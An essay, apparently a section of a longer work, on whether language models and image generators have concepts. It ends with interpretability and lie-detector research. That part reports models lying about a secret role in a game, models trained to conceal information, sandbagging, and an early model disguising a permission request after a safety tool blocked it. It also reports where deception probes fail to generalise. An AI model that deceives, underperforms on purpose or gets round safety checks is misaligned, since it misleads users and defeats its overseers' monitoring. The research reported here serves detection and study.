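Laurence and Margolis think that defenders of prototypes have two replies to the objection that prototypes don't combine. The first follows Fodor, who holds that DOG gets its reference from a law but does not require every complex concept, including DOG OWNER, to do the same. Similarly, a prototype theorist can say that PET and FISH each get their reference with the help of a prototype and that these references combine, without requiring PET FISH to have a prototype built from theirs. The second reply is that a concept has both a core,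 which determines what it refers to, and a prototype, which helps people recognize examples, so only the cores have to combine.

Both replies save the theory by having something other than prototypes combine concepts. On either reply, if a generator that had never seen a pet fish drew a furry trout in a basket, the picture would suggest only that it had stored what pets and fish typically look like. A pet fish is not halfway between a pet and a fish, so the picture would not suggest that the generator could work out what "pet fish" means. A picture of a goldfish would also be weak evidence of that ability, since a generator has probably seen many goldfish, as have most people who give goldfish as their answer.

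A better test would be to ask for a bookcase on a submarine. Bookcases usually have open shelves, and submarines are not usually associated with books, but someone who considers that a submarine tilts might add straps to hold the books in. A system that only blends typical features would have no basis for adding straps unless its training data included something similar.

However, blending is sometimes the right response. A system should blend the two prototypes for "an armchair in the shape of an avocado" but not for "an avocado on an armchair". Both phrases involve the same prototypes, so the difference must come from how the system processes the sentence.

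Image generators can also draw typical features when the prompt rules them out, as when one drew a red strawberry for "yellow strawberry". Such errors suggest that the generator has something like a prototype but cannot reliably change one property of it. A prototype theory can therefore credit a system with part of a concept even if the system cannot combine concepts. An image generator would get credit for information about how things look, and a language model would get more, because text also covers what strawberries taste like, where they grow and what people do with them.

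### Labels that call up images

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) asks readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Most people can do so, and they fill in details such as what the claws are doing and whether the gown is flapping. Shea takes this to show that concepts have two functions. CRAB is a label in working memory that combines freely with other labels, as in a sentence. It also gives access to stored information about crabs, including images, beliefs and expectations about how they move.

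Thinking can then switch between the two. Fisher illustrates this with lavender in *Distinctively Human*. Anyone who accepts that lavender is a purple plant can infer, without picturing anything, that some plants are purple. Someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door might instead imagine how it would look there and how the bees would sound. Shea calls concepts "plug and play" devices because the same label can be plugged into systems for vision, movement, emotion and so on.

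An image generator that drew the crab with ski poles in its claws would have done something like the second job, filling in visual details of a situation that nobody had shown it. But if it can't use the same state for lavender to infer that some plants are purple, it resembles one of the specialized systems more than a thinker who uses them.

Fisher argues that language models have the opposite problem. They can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so. They also don't seem to have anything like long-term memory, because they produce each answer from statistical patterns instead of recalling facts. She concludes that they fail the plug-and-play test for concepts, at least for now, but leaves open whether they pass the other tests.

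Her premise about the senses is out of date for many leading models, which can answer questions about photographs. Some systems can also draw. These models still can't smell lavender, but people without a sense of smell can still think about it. Similarly, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that patients who have lost the ability to make certain movements can still name pictures of tools such as hammers and say what the tools are for.

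A model can accept photographs without simulating, though. To pass the test, it would have to call up visual information while thinking about something absent. Researchers could ask the model how a garden would look, without supplying a picture, and then check whether disrupting its visual states makes its answer worse. Connecting a model to a camera or a robot does not guarantee that it simulates. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot whose language model only breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Other parts of the system control the movements, and the language model does not learn from whether they succeed.

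The premise about memory is doubtful. GPT-4 could usually name a celebrity's mother when the answer was not in the prompt, so the information must have been stored in its parameters. Producing words one at a time does not rule out recall, since people recite poems from memory that way. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict them. An ordinary conversation leaves a model's parameters unchanged, but some systems add a separate memory for new information. In any case, someone who could no longer form lasting memories would not thereby lose the concept LAVENDER.

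In his response in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea is more cautious than Fisher. He agrees that current chatbots do not think in the mixed way he describes in people, and he regards this as a deep difference. But he does not insist that a system must think that way to have concepts. One could define "concept" by the capacity for general-purpose combination alone, and then young children, some animals and many more computer systems might qualify. New combinations would be central evidence for concepts of this kind, but a system could have such concepts without being able to work things out by simulation.

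Shea also doubts that the line between language and perception is as sharp as Fisher suggests. If a model learns from text that red is more like orange than like green, it might have a representation of colours in which it could run simulations. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which GPT-3, which had learned only from text, received examples of colour words paired with numerical colour codes and then did well at producing codes for other colour words. They do not think that an internal state is about colours just because its structure matches theirs, since such matches are easy to find, but the match could contribute if the model also uses it to get things right.

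### What belongs to a label?

Machery (2026), in a review also titled *Concepts at the Interface*, raises a problem that affects any attempt to apply Shea's full theory to models. Shea holds that CAT is a label for certain information, such as visual images of cats. But thinking of cats can also make someone think of poetry, so if CAT labels everything it can call up, it labels too much. One could restrict it to information about cats, but Machery doubts that a routine for moving one's hand, for example, is about cats at all.

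The same problem arises inside a network, where a state that occurs when lavender comes up may influence states for purple, soap, bees and Provence. Researchers can measure these influences, but they can't tell from the measurements which ones connect a concept with its own information and which are mere associations unless someone first explains how the two differ in people.

Machery also sees a tension in how Shea decides when two thoughts contain the same concept. Formal reasoning requires a thinker to be able to match symbols by their form, without considering what they mean, but Shea counts two labels as the same concept if they give access to the same lasting store of information. A possible answer is that labels keep the same form within an episode of reasoning but not across episodes, though Machery asks why they should differ. For models, Shea's theory might not require one unchanging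 vector for lavender, but different vectors that lead to the same information might not be enough for formal reasoning.

Machery's last main criticism concerns relevance. Nearly anything a person knows could matter to a problem, and Shea thinks that concepts help by drawing on specialized systems that already store information about what usually goes with what. Machery replies that if CAT gives access only to a limited store, it will miss relevant information elsewhere, but if it gives access to nearly everything, it no longer works much like a label.

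### One word for several things

These disagreements may be partly about the word "concept". The Open Encyclopedia distinguishes a concept, such as the representation someone uses to think about birds, from a conception, the information that comes with it. People use several kinds of information about a single category, including prototypes, memories of particular examples, and rough theories of what makes something belong to it. Children say that a skunk remains a skunk even if it comes to look and behave like a cat, which a prototype based on looks and behaviour would not predict.

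Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from this variety. Daniel Weiskopf counts each of these structures as a concept, so one person can have several concepts of skunks. Machery argued in 2009 that "concept" does not name a single kind of thing and that the notion should be abandoned. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) keep the notion by treating a concept as a simple representation with links to several kinds of structure.

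One can therefore attribute some of these things to a model and withhold others. A person who can't tell elms from beeches has a concept that refers to elms but very little information about them. A language model has plenty of information about elms, but it is disputed whether any of its states refers to them. An image generator may have a detailed record of how elms look but no representation it could use for inference. Asking whether each of them "has the concept ELM" would hide these differences.

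Attributing different kinds of representation to a model also supports different predictions. If an image generator has a visual prototype of lavender, we can expect it to draw purple flowers in a setting where its training images never showed them, but the prototype gives us no reason to expect it to infer that some plants are purple.

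## What do theories that tie concepts to reasoning say about these models?

A person who judges that lavender is purple can infer that some plants are purple. On Fodor's view, the person already has the concept PURPLE and uses it in the inference. Other philosophers think that being able to make certain inferences is part of having PURPLE. If they are right, a model's ability to make inferences matters more to whether it has concepts than its ability to produce novel combinations.

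### What it takes to have AND

Christopher Peacocke developed this idea in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). His simplest example is conjunction, the concept that English speakers express with "and". Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out the details. Suppose a thinker has a concept C that joins two thoughts, *p* and *q*. C is conjunction if the thinker finds three kinds of inference compelling:

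- from *p* and *q* to *p* C *q*
- from *p* C *q* to *p*
- from *p* C *q* to *q*

The thinker must find these inferences compelling because of their form, whatever *p* and *q* are about. The inferences must also be "primitively" compelling, which means the thinker doesn't derive them from other principles or need anything else to justify them. Someone who accepts "It's cold and wet, so it's wet" only after working it out from a rule in a logic book does not yet have the concept AND.

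The three inferences also determine what C means, because Peacocke assigns it whatever meaning ensures that they never lead from truth to falsehood. The first inference meets this condition only if *p* C *q* is true whenever *p* and *q* are both true. The other two meet it only if *p* C *q* is false whenever either part is false. C therefore has the same truth table as "and".

Few concepts have a possession condition as simple as the one for AND. Peacocke's condition for RED also involves perception, since the thinker must be disposed to judge that something is red on seeing it in suitable circumstances. A model that has only processed text might therefore meet the condition for AND but not the one for RED.

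Peacocke also argued that Evans's generality constraint follows from his own account of concepts. If so, people can recombine their concepts because they have grasped each one, and grasping a concept consists in something other than being able to recombine it.

The requirement that a system respond to form is demanding, because a system can give the right reply for other reasons. Block's conversation machine might print "So it's wet" at the right moment, but only because that reply is on its list. A language model might print it because it has processed thousands of similar sentences. Experiments on a model's internal states can help show whether it is responding to form. Li and Webb, for example, found states that played the same role for many arbitrary tokens, which is roughly what responding to form requires.

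### A parrot that says "red"

The philosopher Robert Brandom contrasts a person with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as the person, and so may a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees. Following Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom argues that the person genuinely observes that a thing is red because the person's report belongs to a network of reasons. The parrot draws no conclusions from "That's red", and it would not take the remark back if someone pointed out that a red lamp was lighting the object.

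According to Brandom (2018), understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it, and what is incompatible with it. Someone who says "The ball is red" is committed to the ball being coloured. Seeing the ball in daylight would entitle them to say it, and the claim is incompatible with the ball being green all over. A parrot can say "red" when it sees red things without knowing any of this. An image generator does the reverse when it draws a red ball on request, and it doesn't need to know any of this either.

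Language models can at least state such consequences and objections. Even so, *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that text-only models may fit only "hyper-inferentialism", the view that relations between sentences are enough to give them content. In Brandom's own version of inferentialism, content also depends on when people apply a word to what they perceive and on what they do as a result. Models that accept pictures could fit that version too.

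### Learning inferential roles from text

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that even text-only models have probably learned much of what matters for meaning. In one of their examples, a postage stamp is, very roughly, something that people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. A model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery therefore has an important part of the concept. Logical words work the same way, since a symbol means AND only if it interacts with TRUE and FALSE in the right way.

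Text can teach these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. Their argument does not depend on the idea that a model's words inherit their reference from human speakers, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a separate reply to sceptics. They do not claim that models have complete human concepts, and they accept that models still need better inference and more robust compositionality.

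Much of their evidence is about similarity. For example, a model trained on text can recover much of the arrangement of colours that people perceive. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, notes that theories of this kind traditionally also require sensitivity to inferential relations. "All" and "some" occur in similar sentences, so a map of similarities might put them close together. But unlike "some of the eggs are broken", "all the eggs are broken" implies that the last egg in the box is broken.

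Hattiangadi and Schoubye maintain that even "and", the easiest case, has no meaning when a model produces it. Whether they are right depends largely on what *p* and *q* can be in the rules for "*p* and *q*". If they must be meaningful claims, a model whose other words mean nothing has nothing to join. Some inferentialists would allow any grammatical sentences. A model could then follow the rules without any prior meanings, but so could a very simple proof-checking program.

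### Which inferences belong to a concept?

Fodor raised a more general problem in *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Peacocke's book. People who have the concept DOG can form the concept DOG BATH and infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, but someone could have DOG without being able to make that inference. So a theory that says inferences make up a concept must separate those inferences from the ones that merely involve the concept, and Fodor doubted that anyone could do this. Even "dogs are animals" might not be part of what makes up DOG, because dogs could turn out to be Martian robots. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) also calls Peacocke's version of the distinction dubious, and it calls his account circular.

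One could instead adopt holism and count every inference as part of the concept. But a vet draws conclusions about dogs that a postman does not, so no two people would have quite the same concept. Neither a language model nor the postman would then have the vet's concept of a dog. A looser standard, on which two thinkers share a concept if their inferences are similar enough, would let models qualify by degrees. Piantadosi and Hill seem to accept this. They point out that "water" already meant something before anyone knew that water was H₂O, and the discovery only made its role richer.

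Another objection is that inference involves standards as well as habits. If a tired accountant regularly forgets to carry a digit in long sums, he is breaking a rule he accepts, not adopting a new kind of addition. A list of what he tends to write would not distinguish the two. Ludwig finds a similar requirement in Peacocke's account, on which the inferences for AND must be correct and not just feel compelling.

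For Brandom, the standards come from a social practice in which people keep track of one another's commitments. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models contribute to communication without really participating in this practice, because it requires reciprocal assessment and accountability. Models can do some of the assessment. A model may withdraw a claim when a user points out a contradiction, or find a contradiction in what the user wrote. But if an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the customer will hold the airline, not the chatbot, to that promise.

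It is less clear that accountability matters for having concepts. A hermit whom nobody has held to account for 30 years can still think that the sunset is red. Brandom's defenders could reply that the hermit learned to reason among other people. They would then have to explain why learning from millions of human arguments is not enough for a model.

### What can be seen through a transparent brick wall?

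On both Peacocke's and Brandom's views, producing the phrase "a transparent brick wall" is weak evidence of having the concept TRANSPARENT, because a parrot could learn to say it. The evidence is much stronger if the system also draws the right inferences from the phrase. New combinations are useful tests of this because some of the usual inferences from each word no longer hold. Brick walls normally block the view, so someone who understands the phrase has to drop that expectation and keep most of their others about brick walls.

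A simple test could put a woman and a cat on opposite sides of a barrier, then ask two questions about each of four barriers.

| Barrier | Can she see the cat through it? | Can the cat walk through it? |
|---|---|---|
| A wall of ordinary bricks | No | No |
| A wall of perfectly clear bricks | Yes | No |
| Strips of black rubber hanging in a doorway | No | Yes |
| Strips of clear plastic hanging in a doorway | Yes | Yes |

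Different errors would suggest different causes. A system that relies on what it has learned about brick walls will answer that the woman cannot see the cat. One that treats "transparent" as if it meant "not really there" will answer that the cat can walk through the bricks. A system that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight answers right. The bricks need to be "perfectly clear" because many glass bricks blur whatever is behind them.

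Some questions should avoid the word "see", such as whether the woman would want a curtain before getting changed. Others should test whether the model can reason backwards from what she sees to what the wall is like. If the lights are on, her eyes are open and she still can't see the cat, that is evidence that the wall isn't transparent. Researchers could then try stranger examples, such as whether a magnetic wooden spoon would pick up paper clips and whether it would still float.

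Part of this test applies to image generators. If a generator is prompted for a cat behind a transparent brick wall and draws the cat showing through the bricks, it has added a consequence that was not in the prompt. But it cannot indicate what would count against the wall being transparent.

A sceptic could object that correct answers are only more output. Someone could indeed train a parrot, or a program, to give the eight answers in the table. The objection weakens as the questions become more varied, and at some point an inferentialist will ask what else there is to understanding the phrase. Peacocke could still require that the system answer for the right reasons, which depends on what happens inside it.

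### When production and understanding come apart

People who can write a good summary can usually recognize one. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) proposed that this connection is weaker in generative models, which learn to reproduce expert work directly. They tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could choose the right response from a list in tasks where the models could also write their own, and whether they could answer questions about texts they had written.

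On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, at least one model did better than people at writing responses but worse at choosing among them. In a summarization task, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. It also wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching house designs, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

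The evidence about pictures was weaker. Midjourney drew them and other programs interpreted them, so the results do not show that any single system could draw what it did not understand. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

Models can also be better at understanding than at producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a range of improvement methods that assume models are better at checking answers than at producing them, and it treats the paradox as an inversion of the usual pattern. *GENIUS* (2026) found that models that both interpret and draw pictures often answered questions about a request correctly but failed to draw what was requested. For an inferentialist, this failure is less serious than producing without understanding, because people who can't draw a transparent wall may still know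 exactly what follows from there being one.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A student who can define a haiku can normally recognize one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models. They note that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A "keystone" is a small set of questions that no person who misunderstood the concept could answer correctly. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone correctly but still gets the concept wrong.

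The researchers used definitions as an initial test of understanding. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to apply it in three ways.

| Task | Reported rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
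| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so 1 corresponds to guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The objection is fair for the first rate, but the post also halves the other two, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

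The post's better objection is that the models were not compared with people. Students often memorize definitions that they can't use. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they did not. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no person would give this combination of answers. Yet many people could explain what a sonnet is, write a bad one and see that it was bad, although GPT-4o's task was much easier. Models also process text as tokens rather than sounds, which may make rhyme unusually hard for them. Millière and Buckner stress that a failure can have causes unrelated to the ability in question. Tokens would not explain the errors in game theory, though.

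The researchers also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to classify what it had produced. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. So some of the errors did not come from a consistent misunderstanding like the student's. In another test, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer.

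These models are now at least a year and a half old. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested nine configurations of newer models on calculations with hidden traps, where the usual method no longer applies. When a model could solve the ordinary version of a problem, it failed the version with a trap between 3% and 36% of the time, and stronger models failed less. But even strong models failed the clearest case of one type of trap, and seven of the nine configurations gave exactly the wrong answer the researchers had predicted. A model might also correctly label a number as the average for a whole layer and then use it as the flow through the surface. An inferentialist would count this kind of error against the model, because it used the right label but drew the wrong consequence.

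*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 falsified definitions that every model in the study accepted. In another 78 cases, the two models that reason in writing before answering both accepted a falsified definition that at least one other model rejected. One such definition stated that a standby component takes over when a failure occurs, without specifying that the failure must be in the primary component. Sometimes a model's written reasoning identified a problem with the definition, but the model accepted it anyway.

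### From descriptions to words

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion using the reverse task in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They showed models examples of descriptions paired with words, then gave a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. They found similar trends in 66 other models.

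To check whether the model was only copying, researchers paired a description with a wrong label, such as a random string, and then asked about the same description. When that mislabeled pair was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. With more correct examples for other concepts, it gave the right word increasingly often.

They then measured how similar the model's internal states were for every pair of concepts. The pattern of similarities changed little once the prompt contained 24 examples, and it resembled people's judgments. Its correlation with human ratings of word pairs was 0.776, compared with 0.464 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. When people picked the odd one out of three pictures, the model's similarities predicted their choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

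Xu and colleagues conclude that human-like conceptual representations can emerge from language prediction alone. Their results are good evidence that models organize everyday things much as people do. But a system could represent the moon as more like the sun than like a spoon and still be unable to infer that lunar eclipses would stop if the moon disappeared. Naming the moon from its description takes only one step, and similar descriptions are common in training text. Models that organized things more like LLaMA3-70B also did better on a range of reasoning tasks (a correlation of 0.831). This suggests that this organization and the ability to make inferences develop together, although larger and better-trained models may simply be better at both.

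The two studies are compatible, because a model can represent the relations between concepts well and still misapply one of those concepts in a quarter of cases.

### Arthritis in the thigh

People misapply concepts too. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts this. Burge argues that the man had a false belief about arthritis, so he must have had the concept ARTHRITIS before the doctor corrected him.

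This is a problem for any theory on which having a concept requires making the right inferences. Greenberg (2000) argues that most leading theories imply that a thinker must fully grasp a concept to have thoughts that involve it. Their defenders usually make an exception for people who defer to others, as the man defers to his doctor. Greenberg instead rejects the requirement. Brandom might add that what the man commits himself to by using the word "arthritis" depends on how his community uses it as well as on what he knows.

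A model's mistakes therefore do not show by themselves that it lacks a concept. But deference requires more than accepting whatever correction is offered. The man changed his mind because he trusts his doctor about arthritis, and he would not have done so because a stranger disagreed. Models sometimes accept corrections from users who are wrong. Researchers could offer a model true and false corrections with equal confidence and see which ones it accepts. They could also check whether a true correction changes the model's related answers, so that it stops recommending arthritis cream for the thigh.

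Deference does not excuse the typical potemkin, however. The man needed his doctor to supply the definition, but GPT-4o had already given the one an expert would give. A better excuse would be that it slipped, as the accountant did. That is believable if its errors are rare and it can correct them, but much less so if it gets 40% of its examples wrong.

Burge also recognized that someone can misunderstand a word too badly to be credited with the concept it expresses. If a man thinks that "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink, we would not conclude that he believes he drinks apes for breakfast. A model that kept answering that transparent walls, doors and boxes hide what is behind them would be closer to this man than to the one with the sore thigh, even if it accepted every correction.

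## Which interpretability and safety claims depend on the answer?

Many claims about models depend only on reliable behaviour. For example, a clinic that uses a language model to sort letters from patients doesn't need to know whether the model has the concept ARTHRITIS, as long as each letter reaches the right doctor. Other claims depend on the model reusing one internal component in different cases, and a few depend on it having concepts in the full sense, as constituents of thought. People often word safety claims as if they were about a model's thoughts, even when a weaker claim would be enough.

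### A feature labelled "deception"

To find features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that approximates a model's activations *h* as a sum of directions from a large stock:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*e*₁ + *z*₂*e*₂ + … + *z*_F*e*_F.

Here *b* is a constant, each *e* is a direction, and each *z* measures how strongly that direction is present. For any one input, most of the *z*'s are zero. There can be more than 100,000 directions, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate each one most strongly and suggest a label, such as "deception".

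Beckmann and Queloz describe three tests of whether a feature's label is accurate. The feature should be active when what the label names is present, reach its strongest activation only then, and change the output in the expected way when researchers amplify it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed all three. Deception is harder to test for because a text can be about deception without deceiving anyone. A feature that was active on spy novels, fraud trials and warnings about scams would fit the label "deception", but it might be inactive while the model misled a user.

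Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding means a single feature unites different manifestations of something, such as a forged invoice and a false alibi as forms of deception. State-of-the-world understanding means the model connects its features to represent how things are, such as a particular invoice being forged. Principled understanding means the model has found a principle behind many separate facts, such as what makes both the invoice and the alibi deceptive.

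A feature that passes the three tests is evidence of conceptual understanding. The claim that a model knows it is deceiving a user is about the state of the world, because the model would have to apply the concept of deception to its own reply. According to Beckmann and Queloz, models learn a distinction only if it improves their output. Recognizing stories about liars clearly helps a model predict text, but it is less obvious that marking its own replies as deceptive would.

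In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked such labels while models were lying. They gave 38 models the transcript of a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know which side it is on. Every model lied at least once. In one set of features, those with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies, and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception features all the way down did not stop the model from lying about its role, although the same method could stop it from mentioning bananas.

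These experiments were small, with as few as two games for some models. They are still a good reason not to rely on a label to identify the state that controls a lie, though the models may have had an internal state for deception.

In the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, its April 2026 report on a new model, Anthropic concluded that early versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive" when they sometimes hid what they were doing. In one case, a safety tool blocked the model's request for extra permissions, and the model tried to get them anyway by disguising the request. Anthropic based its conclusion on features labelled as related to concealment and avoiding suspicion, which were active during such episodes. The conclusion may be true, but the same features might also be active in a model that was checking someone else's request for signs of trickery. To be aware that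 it is deceiving someone, the model must apply the concept of deception to its own actions, and an active feature does not show that it does.

Labeling a feature also assumes that the feature is a stable unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They concluded that the features usefully divide up a model's activations but are not a list of the features the model really uses.

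Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result with 96 autoencoders of 16,384 features each for the older and smaller GPT-2. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group appeared in almost none.

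Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the stable ones. The unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but divided it up differently. They could therefore describe that region accurately even if no individual feature corresponded to anything in it.

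Autoencoders recover some stable units, but a stable feature can still have the wrong label. How much that matters depends on what someone uses the label for. A feature is good enough for finding suspicious passages in transcripts if it is active in the right places. Turning the feature down prevents deception only if the model uses that feature whenever it deceives. Only the claim that the model is aware of deceiving someone requires the model to have the concept of deception.

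### A lie detector has to work on new lies

Under the generality constraint, someone who can recognize a lie about geography told for money should also be able to recognize a lie about history told to please. The constraint does not strictly apply to a probe, which is not a thinker, but it suggests a good test of whether a monitor trained on some topics and some kinds of lie also works on the others.

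Testing a probe on new topics isn't enough to show that it detects lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have detected the game instead.

Some such successes depend on more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined published probes that separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on statements about cities, including negated ones, correctly classified 96% and 99% of negated statements about translation in two versions of Llama 2. A classifier given only the wording was right half the time. So these models have some representation of truth that works across topics, though a model can say something false by mistake,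 without lying.

Four studies from 2026 tested probes on new kinds of dishonesty:

- *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used four language models. The training lies came from models with instructions to deceive. The new ones included cases where a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions.
- Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements of five types, from logic to fiction. They then tested them on sycophantic answers, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.
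- Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on lies about insider trading and on sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose.
- Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on simple facts, paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on ten datasets of more realistic deception.

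The table gives the chance that a probe scores a random dishonest reply higher than a random honest one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Study | Same kind of case as in training | New kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Ying and colleagues | above 0.95 | about 0.55 |
| Yoo and Skapars | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | at least 0.99 on nine of ten datasets | 0.69 |

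A probe can fail this test even if the model has a suitable general representation. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on all of them, including sycophancy. Yoo and Skapars found that between 8 and 15 directions from their original training data were enough to detect the new lies almost as well as a probe trained on those lies. The original data contained the information needed, but the first probe had relied on other directions that didn't carry over to the new lies.

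Better training can help somewhat. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe what each direction seemed to represent, then kept the directions whose descriptions looked likely to apply elsewhere. This raised the score on one insider-trading test from 0.71 to 0.88, but the score on sandbagging only from 0.61 to 0.66. In the audit study, adding more examples of the same kind of lie slightly lowered the average score on new kinds, perhaps because the probe fitted the familiar kind more closely. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear overall gain from using sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations.

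The most demanding test compares a lie with an honest reply in the same words. "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the speaker knows the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) includes 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama 3.3 70B with exactly this wording. Detectors based on deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random directions could. Another detector compared the model's states for questions it could answer with its states for unanswerable ones. It separated the lies from the honest replies in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

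Even a fairly good lie detector can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of honest replies, no detector they tested in this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that catches 47% of lies would flag 47 of the 100 lies in 100,000 replies, along with 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. Fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

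*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares how well lie detectors work on models that lie because a prompt tells them to and on models trained to lie. The researchers trained models to conceal something. One treated every user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Detectors that did not use the models' written reasoning had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85 for prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 for trained ones. This was despite the researchers training the detectors separately for each model.

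The best of these detectors read each model's activations as it answered whether it had lied. It scored 0.85 when a prompt rather than training produced the same secret about gender, so the training probably caused the drop. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

One response is to use several specialized probes. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset, the average rose from 0.69 to 0.80. But if a separate module for each kind of thing does not amount to a concept, as Aguilera Dreyse argued about bees, then a set of specialized probes does not amount to a general lie detector. The set would be enough if it covered every kind of lie, but it offers little protection against a kind nobody had thought of. A probe could catch a new kind of lie without the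 model having the concept LIE, but the model would have to form an internal state common to old and new lies, even if it didn't use that state, and the probe would have to read it.

### Grasping honesty and being guided by it

Suppose developers train a model not to invent citations, exaggerate its work or flatter people. A user then asks it to write a recommendation letter for a former employee without mentioning that he stole from the till. Every sentence in the letter could be true, but the letter would still mislead the next employer. If the model objects, its developers might say it has grasped honesty and applied it to a new case.

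The model has to recognize that the letter would be dishonest, which takes something more general than a rule against false sentences, and this recognition has to affect what it writes. A good con artist can recognize dishonesty very well, since he has to know what will strike people as honest, so he has the concept HONESTY but isn't guided by it.

Ying and colleagues found a similar gap inside Llama 3.3 70B. Some directions in its activations distinguished truth from falsehood in every domain, while others worked in only one. Pushing the activations along a single-domain direction raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but pushing them along a general direction slightly lowered it. The general directions may play no part in making the model's output truthful. If so, the model has a general representation of truth, but its truthfulness depends on several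 narrower ones, so there is less reason to expect it to stay truthful in new situations.

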